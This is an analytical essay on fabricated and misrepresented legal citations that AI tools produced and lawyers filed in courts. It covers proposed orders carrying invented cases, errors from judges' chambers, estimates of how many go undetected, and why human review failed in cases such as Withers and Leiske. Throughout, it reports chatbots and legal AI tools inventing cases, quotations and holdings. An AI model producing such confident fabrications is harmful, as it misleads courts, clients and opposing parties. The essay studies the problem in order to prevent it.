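Charlotin's database lists invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented authorities separately. For *Mata*, Charlotin counts ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented authorities. Some entries involve no invented cases. Charlotin lists *LaRoche v. Sterett* for a single false quotation, and *Matter of Matos*, in which the lawyer received a public censure, for three misrepresented cases. By October 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the claim.

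The true share is probably higher, because invented cases are easier to prove than strained readings of real decisions, which a lawyer can defend. Even specialists sometimes disagree about whether a decision supports the claim it is cited for. When Verma asked three legal analysts to judge a sample of citations, they agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time.

Misused cases are also less likely to qualify for the database, because misdescribing a real case is much weaker evidence of AI use than citing a nonexistent one. A judge who finds a misleading citation may reject the argument without mentioning AI.

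When someone reviews a whole set of filings, they often find at least as many misused cases as invented ones. The numbers were equal in *Mattox*, and misused cases outnumbered invented ones in *Landberg* and *Jordan*. These reviews are a biased sample because an invented case prompted some of them, and a brief that misuses only real cases doesn't give readers the same reason to check everything else.

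LePhantomCite offers a little evidence from outside the courts. The researchers confirmed only 42 of 300 model-generated descriptions of holdings as correct, even though they had favoured descriptions that the earlier study labelled as free of hallucination. The models were older and had to identify each case from its reference and year, so the 86% error rate is much higher than one would expect from a current model with search. The result still shows that models can misdescribe real cases far more often than they invent cases.

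A judge who has found an invented case already has grounds for a sanction and doesn't need to check whether the brief describes the genuine cases correctly. The 1,270 matters with no recorded misuse may therefore include many in which nobody looked for it.

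## What happens when nobody notices before the judge rules?

In *Lacey*, the special master was about to rely on an invented case when he looked it up. Other judges have signed rulings that cite invented cases, often because one side's lawyer had drafted the ruling.

### Orders that a party writes

After deciding a dispute, an American trial judge often asks one side's lawyer, usually the winner's, to put the decision in writing. The lawyer submits a proposed order, the other side can object to its wording, and the judge edits, rejects or signs it. A signed order has the same force as one the judge wrote. The practice saves time in courts where judges have many cases and few staff.

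Having a lawyer draft the order also makes an invented case harder to catch. A lawyer who cited one in a brief can copy it into the proposed order. By then the judge has decided the matter and may read the draft mainly to see whether it matches the decision. In the *Torres Campos* case, the court approved the draft as conforming to its oral ruling, but a draft can conform even if every case it cites is fake. The other side's lawyer may care more about what the order requires the client to do than about the cases it cites.

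### *Shahid v. Esaam*

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) may be the first Georgia appeal to deal with the problem. Sufyan Esaam had divorced Nimat Shahid in July 2022 after notifying her only by publication, a method meant for spouses who can't be found. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not looked for her properly. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases that appear not to exist. The trial court refused Shahid's request in an order that Lynch had apparently prepared and that relied on two of those cases.

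Shahid's side noticed the two fictitious cases and pointed them out in her application for permission to appeal. The application succeeded on 18 July 2024, when the Court of Appeals of Georgia ruled in *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024). Lynch's response came after the October petition, so detection took at most about nine and a half months.

Lynch did not answer the accusation in her appeal brief. Seven of the brief's 15 citations were to nonexistent cases, and four were to real cases unrelated to the point. She cited an invented case to support a request for attorney's fees. The court ordered her to pay Shahid a $2,500 penalty, the most its rules allow.

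In June 2025, the court vacated the order and required a new hearing. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the order's reliance on two nonexistent cases rebutted that presumption.

### *Torres Campos v. Munoz*

An order with the same defect survived in the California Court of Appeal case *Joan Pablo Torres Campos v. Leslie Ann Munoz* (2026). Torres wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, after his domestic partnership with Munoz ended. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free. Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer that she would rely on *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, and Munoz cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court. The citation for *Twigg* leads to a criminal case. There is a real *Teegarden*, but it has a different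 citation and year and concerns spousal support. Munoz had got *Twigg* from a blogger's Reddit article on pet custody.

A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard the dispute on 19 September 2024, did not order visitation, and told the lawyer for Torres, who had lost, to write up the result. That lawyer put both invented cases into the written order. Neither side's lawyer had looked up *Twigg*, and neither had the commissioner, although one search would have exposed it.

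Torres appealed, but the appeal court dismissed the case in August 2025 because he had not filed an opening brief. His side first pointed out the invented cases in its second motion to revive the appeal, more than ten months after the hearing. Bonar called the accusation baseless and blamed the other side's "failure to conduct basic legal research". She supplied two more references for *Twigg* and an exact decision date, all false.

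The lawyer admitted that *Twigg* was fictitious only after the court demanded a copy. She said she had assumed that citations in the trial court's official record "had already been vetted", although she and her client had put them there. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* takes its title from this process, in which an invented case gains credibility by passing through real legal documents.

The appeal court held that the family court had abused its discretion by relying on fictional cases. But it also held that Torres had forfeited the complaint, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected to the citations. The forfeiture rule encourages parties to raise an error while the trial judge can still fix it. The court could have made an exception, but thought that would excuse the lawyer's failure to check. It affirmed the order and fined Bonar $5,000.

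The California case differs from *Shahid* mainly in who drafted the order. The result seems fair as a judgment on the two lawyers, because reversing the order would have rewarded the side that wrote it. It is harder on Torres, who probably knew no more about *Twigg* than the commissioner did. It also leaves in force an order that cites no real authority for its main reasoning, though a trial court's order does not bind other courts.

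The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* includes a passage about judges that the court added eight days after its decision. Judges were already supposed to verify AI-generated material under a state standard, but on its face the standard seemed to cover only judges and staff who use AI themselves. The court wrote that it was equally important for judges and staff who don't use AI to verify the citations in lawyers' proposed orders.

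### A murder case in Georgia

A Georgia trial court issued another such order on 12 September 2025, 74 days after the *Shahid* decision. *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026) describes how the court refused a new trial to Payne, who had received a life sentence plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had used AI to draft the proposed order and the State's briefs opposing a new trial, and had not verified the citations.

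Payne appealed to the state's Supreme Court, which heard argument on 18 March 2026. Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* reports that Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie the order cited at least five cases that do not exist. Leslie replied that the order she submitted had been revised, but Peterson said the same cases were in her own brief. According to Law & Crime, her draft was 37 pages and the signed order was 33. Someone in the trial court may have edited the draft without noticing the invented cases, although the difference could also be formatting.

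The justices seem to have caught the fabrications themselves, at most 187 days after the order. Land complained about the time and resources the justices had spent discovering the misconduct, and did not credit Payne's lawyers with raising it. After the argument, Leslie identified 12 more bad citations in her trial court filings and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief. The justices found another misused case that she had not listed.

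The appeal court suspended the lawyer from practising before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order. The trial court had to write a new order without help from either side's lawyers. By then, 235 days had passed since the first order, and no appeal court had considered whether Payne deserved a new trial.

The next month, Georgia's Court of Appeals reviewed an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that the order misquoted cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent and relied on at least one hallucinated case. The court found it "regrettable" that the trial court had identified none of these errors. Elletson (2026) reports in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* that the court overturned the order and held the school district immune from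 some of the claims that Black former principals had brought in three race discrimination suits.

Some trial judges have responded with rules for the people who draft orders. Eleven days after *Shahid*, a judge in Atlanta issued the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs. A colleague adopted a similar one, the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026). Each applies only in the issuing judge's division. Certification gives drafters a reason to check their citations, but it doesn't provide anyone else to check them for the judge.

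### Errors that began in chambers

In July 2025, two federal judges had to withdraw rulings that contained errors made by their own staff. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both in October. They replied through the head of the federal courts' administrative office, giving the dates and explaining how the errors arose.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals was handling a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against a chambers policy that he had only communicated verbally. An early draft of his opinion reached the docket on 30 June, before the usual review. A defence lawyer, named in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* as Andrew Lichtman of Willkie Farr & Gallagher, reported the mistakes in a letter of 22 July, 22 days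 later. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Law360's *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation* dates the corrected version to 19 August, 50 days after the original.

In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, an emergency ruling that preserves the status quo. The order appeared on 20 July. Wingate (2025) wrote that the defendants filed a motion to clarify or correct it, which the plaintiffs did not oppose, and that a new order replaced it on 23 July. Someone on the defendants' side must therefore have noticed the errors within three days.

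Opponents caught the errors in both rulings, and neither judge's letter suggests that chambers had noticed first. The judges differ slightly on what went wrong. Neals stressed that the intern had broken the rules, while Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight", meaning that the clerk's draft had skipped the final review.

Both judges wrote that their chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools. If so, the mistake was more in filing the drafts than in checking them. But the only evidence for this usual review is the judges' own word. Both letters also contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," so the judges probably did not write their explanations independently.

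These mistakes were also of a kind that checking whether each cited case exists would not have exposed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the two orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who did not appear in the case and attributed fake quotes to defendants. A defendant's lawyer is well placed to notice a quote that the client never said.

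| Ruling | Who wrote the text | Who noticed | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | Apparently the winner's lawyer | Losing side | At most 9½ months after the first false filing | Vacated, new hearing |
| *Torres Campos* | The loser's lawyer | Losing side | More than 10 months after the hearing | Affirmed |
| *Payne* | Mostly the prosecutor | Apparently the Supreme Court | At most 187 days after the order | Vacated, new order |
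| Neals's opinion | Chambers, with an intern's AI research | Losing side | 22 days after the ruling | Withdrawn the next day |
| Wingate's order | A law clerk, with AI | Losing side | At most 3 days after the ruling | Replaced |

The losing side noticed the errors in four of the five cases, which makes sense because it has the most to gain from finding a defect. Errors that came from judges' chambers may have surfaced faster because they were new to everyone when the ruling came out. In *Shahid* and *Payne*, the other side's lawyers had already seen the invented cases in a brief and may have had no reason to look at them again.

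Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case. Courts could ask lawyers who submit proposed orders to attach the same printouts. The drafter of the *Torres Campos* order would have discovered the problem when trying to print *Twigg*.

Both judges removed their faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them, but this also makes the errors harder to study. Wingate's order survives as an exhibit to a later motion. If a senator had not asked questions, the public might never have learned how the errors arose.

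### How many does nobody catch?

These rulings are all known because someone eventually noticed the fabricated citations. In the *LeTennier* foreclosure, a court granted a motion that cited invented cases, which were found only because later fabrications prompted a search of the borrower's earlier filings. There must be other such rulings that nobody has looked for.

A simple calculation shows how misses multiply. Suppose that opponents catch 60% of fabricated citations and chambers catch half of the rest. The share that gets past both is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Now suppose that in a busier court, opponents catch only 20% and chambers a quarter of the rest. The share that gets through is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. All of these rates are invented:

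| Invented example | Attentive readers | Busy court, weak opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations filed | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by opponents | 60 | 20 |
| Caught by chambers | 20 | 20 |
| Caught by nobody | 20 | 60 |

Someone who counted only the known cases would find 80 in the first court and 40 in the second. The second court would appear to have half as many fabrications, even though three times as many had gone undetected there.

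Real courts probably differ in this way, though nobody knows by how much. Daily Journal singles out busy family courts, where proposed orders are routine. A party in a family case may have no lawyer, and a defendant who never appears won't check the other side's citations. Shahid's original divorce went through without her. Federal courts can be short of time too, as the judge in *Elizondo* complained.

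The calculation also depends on chambers catching half of the fabricated citations that opponents *miss*, which is harder than catching half of all of them. Opponents probably miss the more plausible ones, and a judge may take their silence to mean the citations are fine. If chambers catch only a fifth of what opponents miss, 32% go undetected instead of 20%.

Growing workloads could make this worse without the statistics showing it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models what happens when AI lets people submit more material, such as court filings, than reviewers have time to examine. In the model, reviewers who fall behind detect a smaller share of the errors, and institutions respond only to detected errors. Suppose readers catch 80 of 100 fabricated citations one year. The next year, filings double, and the same readers working the same hours catch 80 of 200 fabricated citations. They miss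 120 instead of 20, but the number caught hasn't changed.

Naito presents the capacity limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis, though patent offices provide some evidence for it. When a promotion leaves examiners with less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The model fits misrepresented cases better than nonexistent ones, because it excludes errors that a mechanical check can settle, and looking up a case in a database is nearly such a check. Still, the possible capacity limit is a reason not to treat the falling number of new cases in 2026 as proof that fewer fabrications are reaching judges.

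### Could anyone measure the misses?

Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) puts the publicly reported American cases at more than 550 in February 2026, acknowledges that the true number is unknown, and argues for mandatory reporting of AI-related sanctions. Such reporting would fill gaps in the record of caught fabrications, which favours those that lead to a written decision, but it would not reveal fabrications that everyone missed.

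A method biologists use to count fish in a lake could estimate how many fabricated citations go unnoticed, if opponents and chambers searched separately. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If opponents found 60 fabricated citations, chambers found 50, and 30 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100. The two groups together would have found 80, so an estimated 20 would have gone unnoticed.

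The overlap between the fabricated citations that opponents find and those that chambers find could be used to estimate how many both miss, but only if they search separately. Courts rarely produce such data, because chambers normally read the opponent's complaint before or while checking the brief. *Lifetime Well* is an exception, since chambers searched before the opponent responded. Even with separate searches, the estimate would probably be too low, because both would tend to find the same obvious fabrications, and the large overlap would wrongly suggest that few remained.

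An audit of filings avoids this difficulty. In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, Ash (2026) asks what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. A sample of that size could give a useful estimate of how many documents contain errors, but probably not of how many fabrications go unnoticed. If 1% of documents contained a fabricated citation, the sample would include about ten such documents. If nobody had noticed two of those ten, the best estimate of the miss rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 56%. At that rate, an audit would need about 10,000 documents to find a hundred with fabrications.

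Yin's audit of scientific papers suggests an easier way to estimate the number of fabrications. Some references matched no known publication even before language models existed, because of typos and gaps in the databases. The study treats that earlier rate as a baseline and counts only the increase since then as a sign of hallucination, so nobody has to prove that any particular reference is fake. A researcher could similarly compare the share of unmatched citations in court briefs from 2021 and 2026. If it had risen from 10% to 10.5%, about one citation in 200 in the 2026 briefs would probably be fabricated.

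The comparison would have to account for changes in what the databases cover and in how often lawyers cite Westlaw numbers. Even a small change in coverage could hide a rise of half a percentage point or produce a false one. An excess of unmatched citations would measure only how many fabricated citations reached the courts. A researcher would still have to check the dockets to learn how many of them no reader caught.

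## Why did the filing lawyers' own review fail?

A lawyer who looks up every citation before filing will discover any case that doesn't exist, whether a program or a person invented it. Lawyers caught with fabricated citations usually concede that they skipped this lookup and give a reason. The best way to prevent a repeat depends on that reason. Training helps if lawyers don't know that chatbots invent cases, and a Westlaw subscription helps if they can't afford to check. Neither helps much if each lawyer on a brief assumes that another one has checked the citations.

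### What lawyers tell judges

The lawyers in 404 Media's September 2025 collection blamed illness, a death in the family, an internet outage and a three-day deadline, but most often they blamed their assistants. In seven of the 12 accounts it describes individually, someone other than the lawyer responsible for the filing had written the draft or done the research. In *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted for using AI*, Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 sanctions cases and found that the most common excuse since 2023 was not knowing that anyone had used AI. The two collections overlap because both started from Charlotin's database.

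Some lawyers never checked the cases they cited. One in Florida took on an appeal for free, realized he had little experience with appeals, and paid a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read and finalized the draft, then filed it without looking at any of the cases it cited.

Others thought they were using something more reliable than a chatbot. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly told judges they had taken the tool for the equivalent of a legal database such as Westlaw. Belanger describes a California lawyer who claimed he had mistaken Google's AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, for ordinary search results.

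That mistake is easier to make with products sold for legal research. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania imposed a $4,000 sanction for a motion with eight fake citations. According to a description quoted in Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026), the citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's study that name a tool, six involved a Westlaw product and three a Lexis one.

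Some of those attributions may be wrong, because courts often have only the lawyer's word for which tool produced a citation. A Louisiana lawyer blamed Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted research tool. When the judge demanded the research history, it emerged that the citations came from another lawyer, who was suspended from practice. She had only assumed that the suspended lawyer used Westlaw. According to Belanger, she eventually agreed that Westlaw had not generated the citations.

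A few lawyers did check, but with a chatbot. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. The lawyer in *Noland* asked ChatGPT to "enhance" his briefs, ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors, and never read the enhanced versions himself. A second program is much more useful if it looks the cases up, as GPT-5 did with search tools in the Princeton test.

Deadlines are another common explanation. In *Kaur v. Desso*, a lawyer whose client faced removal from the United States blamed the rush to file. Judge Nardacci replied that the need to check the AI's output came first. Lawyers in Michigan told a court that their internet connection had failed while they were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline. They said they therefore missed incorrect text that AI had added to their descriptions of several cases.

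Time pressure explains the Michigan errors better than it explains missing an invented case, which takes only one search to detect. A lawyer who had not checked her own brief for nonexistent cases resisted paying the other side for its checking by arguing that typing a citation into Lexis or Westlaw takes only 7.6 seconds. At that speed, checking a brief with 40 citations for nonexistent cases would take about five minutes.

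Convenience mattered in an Alabama case with a similar deadline. James Johnson, a court-appointed lawyer, was at an out-of-state hospital with a relative recovering from surgery when he learned that the court had moved up his client's conference. He could have used Fastcase, a research database that the state bar provides, but it needed a separate browser window. Ghostwriter Legal, an AI add-on, had appeared in his Microsoft Word sidebar. He told the court that switching between programs with a laptop's touchpad was "tedious" and that he "unfortunately fell victim to the allure" of the program that was already open.

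Johnson knew that ChatGPT was unreliable but said he had not expected a legal tool to be unreliable too. Judge Terry Moorer pointed out that Ghostwriter Legal's information made clear that it used ChatGPT by default. He called Johnson's conduct "tantamount to bad faith" and fined him $5,000. The client dismissed Johnson immediately, and Johnson has appealed against the sanctions. Even if his account is entirely true, it is hard to say whether the error was caused by the deadline, the family emergency, his mistaken belief or a laptop that was awkward to use.

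### Automation bias and verification drift

Legg, McNamara and Alimardani (2025), in *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Litigation*, point to automation bias and verification drift as psychological reasons why both lawyers and self-represented litigants file AI output without verifying it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's answer too readily, even when there is reason to doubt it. In verification drift, someone who starts out knowing that the output needs checking finds it fluent and convincing, gradually grows more confident in it, and stops checking.

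Schwartz is a better example of automation bias than of verification drift, because he had never used ChatGPT for research before. A Washington, D.C., lawyer quoted by 404 Media fits verification drift better. After 20 years with Westlaw, the lawyer started using Lexis's AI tool and "never had a problem or issue" with it until a brief included a case that did not exist. The lawyer admitted ignoring Lexis's warning to double-check the citations. It is unclear from the account whether the lawyer checked them in the early months, so there may have been no habit of checking to lose.

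A model by Restrepo and colleagues suggests why a lawyer's trust in a chatbot could peak just before it fabricates a case. They treat the chatbot as a system that chooses among four kinds of content: case facts, sound legal argument, an unsettled legal question and fabricated law. They represent each kind as a short list of numbers. At every step, the system generates whichever kind best matches a weighted average of the conversation so far. In their example, based on *Mata*, it generates two steps of facts and six of sound argument, then switches to a fabricated case. A lawyer who checked the first few paragraphs and found them accurate might check the next ones less carefully.

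This is a good argument against checking only the beginning of a brief, but it is not evidence about lawyers. The researchers chose the numbers for their example and reduced a language model with many layers to a single component, which they call an intentional simplification. Their calculation shows that a long run of correct text can precede an invented case, but not how often that happens or whether it leads readers to check less.

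Automation bias also can't explain the conduct of a lawyer who didn't know AI was involved. If the most common excuse in Belanger's cases is true, many of the lawyers who signed the filings thought they were relying on a person. The bias might still explain why the paralegal or colleague who used the AI trusted it.

### Ignorance, cost, carelessness or dishonesty?

According to Pfefferkorn, in many of the 114 cases the lawyer did not understand that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. That misunderstanding was plausible in 2023 but is much less so now. Carla Wale, director of the law library at the University of Washington School of Law, told Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that she was surprised people were still making the mistake after so much news coverage.

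Lawyers who file fabricated citations again after a sanction are the clearest evidence that knowing the risk isn't enough to prevent the mistake. After a federal court fined a lawyer named Rajan $2,500, he was back before it in 2026 for the same conduct. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, he asked the judge for whatever was reasonable "to stop me from this nonsense", and the judge fined him $5,000. But repeat offenders are a small minority in Pfefferkorn's study, so not knowing the risk could still explain many first offences.

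The cost of databases is a real problem for small practices, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason their review failed. Some lawyers have blamed cost or a similar problem. One in Iowa had trouble logging in to Westlaw, and William Panichi, a lawyer in Illinois, said he had been tempted by AI while "between research software". If cost were the main cause, lawyers without a subscription would still check the citations they could look up for free, and the fabrications left in their briefs would mostly be Westlaw or Lexis numbers. But filings with fake Westlaw numbers usually also contain invented citations to printed reporters. Johnson also had a database from his state bar and didn't open it.

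Ordinary carelessness is a simpler explanation. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession says failure to verify is a key cause of fake citations and flawed legal reasoning, but notes that both problems appeared in court well before ChatGPT. Its researchers think AI tools "facilitate and amplify" existing bad habits. A lawyer who never checked a trusted colleague's citations used to risk a typo or a strained reading of a real case, but may now cite a case that doesn't exist.

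Lawyers are often dishonest after a fabricated citation is discovered, but probably much less often before. Knowingly citing an invented case would be foolish, since the lie is so easy to expose. Some lawyers do file citations they have reason to doubt, as the lawyer in *Flycatcher* did when he could not verify some of his. In August 2026, a judge sitting in Delaware's federal court distinguished a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments "without proper review" from one in *Mata* who knew before a submission that the full text of a case could not be found but did not say so (Choe-Groves, 2026). She warned the Delaware lawyer but did not sanction him.

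Lawyers may be tempted to give a false explanation once their errors are discovered. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an assistant US attorney who filed made-up quotations and then told the court that he had submitted a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour. Michigan Public describes another lawyer who denied using AI and said he had uploaded the wrong draft. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the defendants' lawyers in *Ader* first denied using unvetted AI and later admitted it.

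These lies are poor evidence that a lawyer knew the citations were doubtful when filing them, because a lawyer who was merely careless has nearly as much reason to lie.

### What would separate these explanations?

Explanations that lawyers offer to avoid punishment are weak evidence, because ignorance and overwork sound better to a judge than indifference. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the lawyers who file invented cases didn't know that chatbots make them up, and 90% of those lawyers plead ignorance, but so do 60% of the ones who knew. A judge who hears the plea should then raise the probability that the lawyer was ignorant only from 50% to 60%. Whatever the actual percentages are, the plea can't be strong evidence if lawyers in both groups often make it.

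Admissions that make the lawyer look worse deserve more weight. Panichi had little to gain from exaggerating when he conceded that he "barely did any personal work" on an appeal for which he had charged a higher fee than usual. The court ordered him to give up the $6,925.62 he had received and pay another $1,000.

Records that the lawyer made before anyone questioned the citations are better still. The Louisiana explanation failed when the judge asked for the research history. In *Leiske*, Will ordered the lawyer to provide a timeline of how he had used the AI tool, including who had entered the prompts. She also asked what instructions the paralegal had received, whether anyone had used Westlaw or Lexis to check the citations, and whether the lawyer had opened the decisions before filing his correction. With such answers from a hundred cases, a researcher could distinguish lawyers who never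 searched for a case from those who searched, found nothing and filed anyway.

An experiment would be more convincing, because courts see only the failures. Researchers could give practising lawyers a draft brief with a few invented cases, ask them to get it ready for filing, and record every lookup. They could then vary one condition at a time:

| Explanation | What to vary | Expected result if the explanation is right |
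|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Warn half the lawyers that chatbots invent cases | Those lawyers check more |
| Cost | Give half of them free access to Westlaw | They check more, especially Westlaw-only citations |
| Time pressure | Give half of them an extra day | They check more |
| Automation bias | Tell half that AI wrote the draft and half that a colleague did | Lawyers check the AI draft less |
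| Verification drift | Supply several accurate drafts before the faulty one | Checking declines from draft to draft |
| Reliance on colleagues | Tell half that another lawyer will also review the draft | Those lawyers check less |

If none of these changes made much difference, ordinary carelessness would be the most likely explanation. The experiment would probably overstate how much lawyers check in practice, because they would know someone was watching, but it could still show which conditions matter most. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on practising lawyers.

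The evidence so far fits different causes for different people. Many of those who used the AI seem to have trusted it too much, and many of those who signed the resulting filings trusted the person who sent them the draft.

### Why didn't extra reviewers help?

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* is the clearest example, because four lawyers on two opposing sides were involved and none of them checked the citations. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the Mississippi city of Aberdeen over legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and local counsel from Mississippi. The two sides filed three documents citing six nonexistent cases, four from the city's side and two from Withers's. Three of the six citations were to printed reporters and could have been looked up by anyone for free.

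In her sanctions order of 8 June 2026 in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explains what each lawyer did. The court found the invented cases itself, and all four lawyers learned of them from its order to show cause in December 2025. Each side had therefore missed the other's invented cases as well as its own. One of the city's invented cases had a docket number containing "SA", Aycock's initials, which also appear in the docket number of *Withers*, so the AI had apparently attributed the invented decision to her.

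Withers's lead lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, practised alone and had no AI policy. She had used a drafting program called First Drafts for about six months. She told Aycock that she hadn't known that AI could invent cases or what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her, because courts had discussed the problem so widely. Two months after the hearing, Wilson cited more nonexistent cases in a bankruptcy court filing.

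The city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, was a partner at a Texas firm that did have a policy, which required lawyers to independently verify the output of its new research software. Most of the legal training courses she attended in 2025 covered AI. She first told Aycock that the software produced results for the places where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, Williams said it was supposed to cover the region. Aycock found that Williams knew the software was not designed for Mississippi law and had acted in bad faith by using it anyway.

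Local counsel on both sides should have been a second check. Shauncey Ridgeway discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson but did not look at the citations. Mark McClinton had previously let Williams add his signature to filings he had not read. He did not see the city's two documents before she filed them, and he did not read them when the court's automatic notice arrived. Both said they did not know their co-counsel were using AI.

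Neither Ridgeway nor McClinton used AI in practice, so a rule telling lawyers to verify their own AI output would not have applied to them. McClinton's arrangement with Williams would have been just as risky if Williams had made up the cases without AI. Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp".

She barred Wilson and Williams from appearing in the district for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. She fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case, finding that they had been negligent but had not acted in bad faith. These sanctions left both clients without a lawyer. Local counsel in the Delaware federal case of November 2026 also trusted a colleague but was not sanctioned.

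In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them. Two other lawyers at the firm, whose names were also on the motions, relied on him and did not check the additions. The firm had what the court called "internal controls designed to protect court filings from counterfeit citations". The judge disqualified all three lawyers from the case but did not sanction the firm.

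The Butler Snow lawyers may have felt safe because they were confident about the law. A lawyer who already knows the rule wants a citation for it and has little reason to read the case. The firm pointed out that real cases supported the same propositions, but the judge called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to give credit for it, reasoning that leniency would tempt lawyers who are already sure of their conclusions. Williams made the same argument in *Withers*, and Aycock rejected it too.

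Five lawyers signed the brief in *Lexos*, the Kansas patent case. One had used ChatGPT, and the others relied on him. The court held all five responsible and described the duty to verify as "nondelegable", meaning that a lawyer can't hand it to someone else. In *Gentry v. Thompson*, a New Orleans case, Barbier (2026) ordered four defence lawyers to explain a brief that cited nine nonexistent cases. 404 Media's *Lawyers Caught Citing AI-Hallucinated Cases Call It a 'Cautionary Tale'* describes a Wyoming case in which several lawyers at one firm had to account for eight nonexistent cases.

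| Case | Who used the AI | Who else could have caught the error | Whom or what they relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Withers*, plaintiff | Lead lawyer | Local counsel | Discussions of the draft with the lead lawyer |
| *Withers*, city | Lead lawyer | Local counsel | A habit of letting the lead lawyer sign for him |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | A partner | Two colleagues | The partner |
| *Lexos* | One of the signers | The other four signers | The lawyer who used ChatGPT |

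The two firms in *Lacey* made much the same mistake when one put the other's research into a brief without asking where it came from.

Adding reviewers can make a fabricated case more likely to reach the court. If a lawyer working alone looks up the citations half the time, a fabricated case has a 50% chance of getting through. If four lawyers each did the same independently, the chance would fall to about 6%. But if each checked only 10% of the time because three others were also signing, it would rise to about 66%. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much a second signature reduces checking. But they show why a court can't infer from four signatures that anyone checked the citations.

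A firm could avoid this by naming one person who must open every case and keep a copy, while the other signers confirm that the copies exist. All of them would still be responsible for the filing. Courts increasingly hold people other than the drafter to account. In a New York order that FindLaw reproduces, a judge required a defence lawyer's firm to answer for her citations through its managing or supervising lawyer. Professional rules also make supervisors responsible for junior lawyers and staff. As an example of failed supervision, Restrepo and colleagues cite a senior lawyer in Massachusetts who tried to blame "interns" for fictitious citations.

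### The chair of the AI subcommittee

Richard Rollo, who signed the faulty brief in *Leiske*, knew more about the risks of AI than most lawyers. He chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Wilmington law firm, and led some of its internal training. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* recounts the sanctions decision that Will issued on 13 November 2026.

Rollo used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense the brief's arguments. The firm had not approved the tool for general use, but he was leading a trial of it. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review. When the defendants complained, he blamed an oversight in the paralegal's cite-check in his first letter to the court. Will replied that a lawyer can't meet the duty by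 relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

The firm's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI ethics training before Rollo filed the brief. Despite the policy and training, nobody opened the cited decisions and compared them with the brief.

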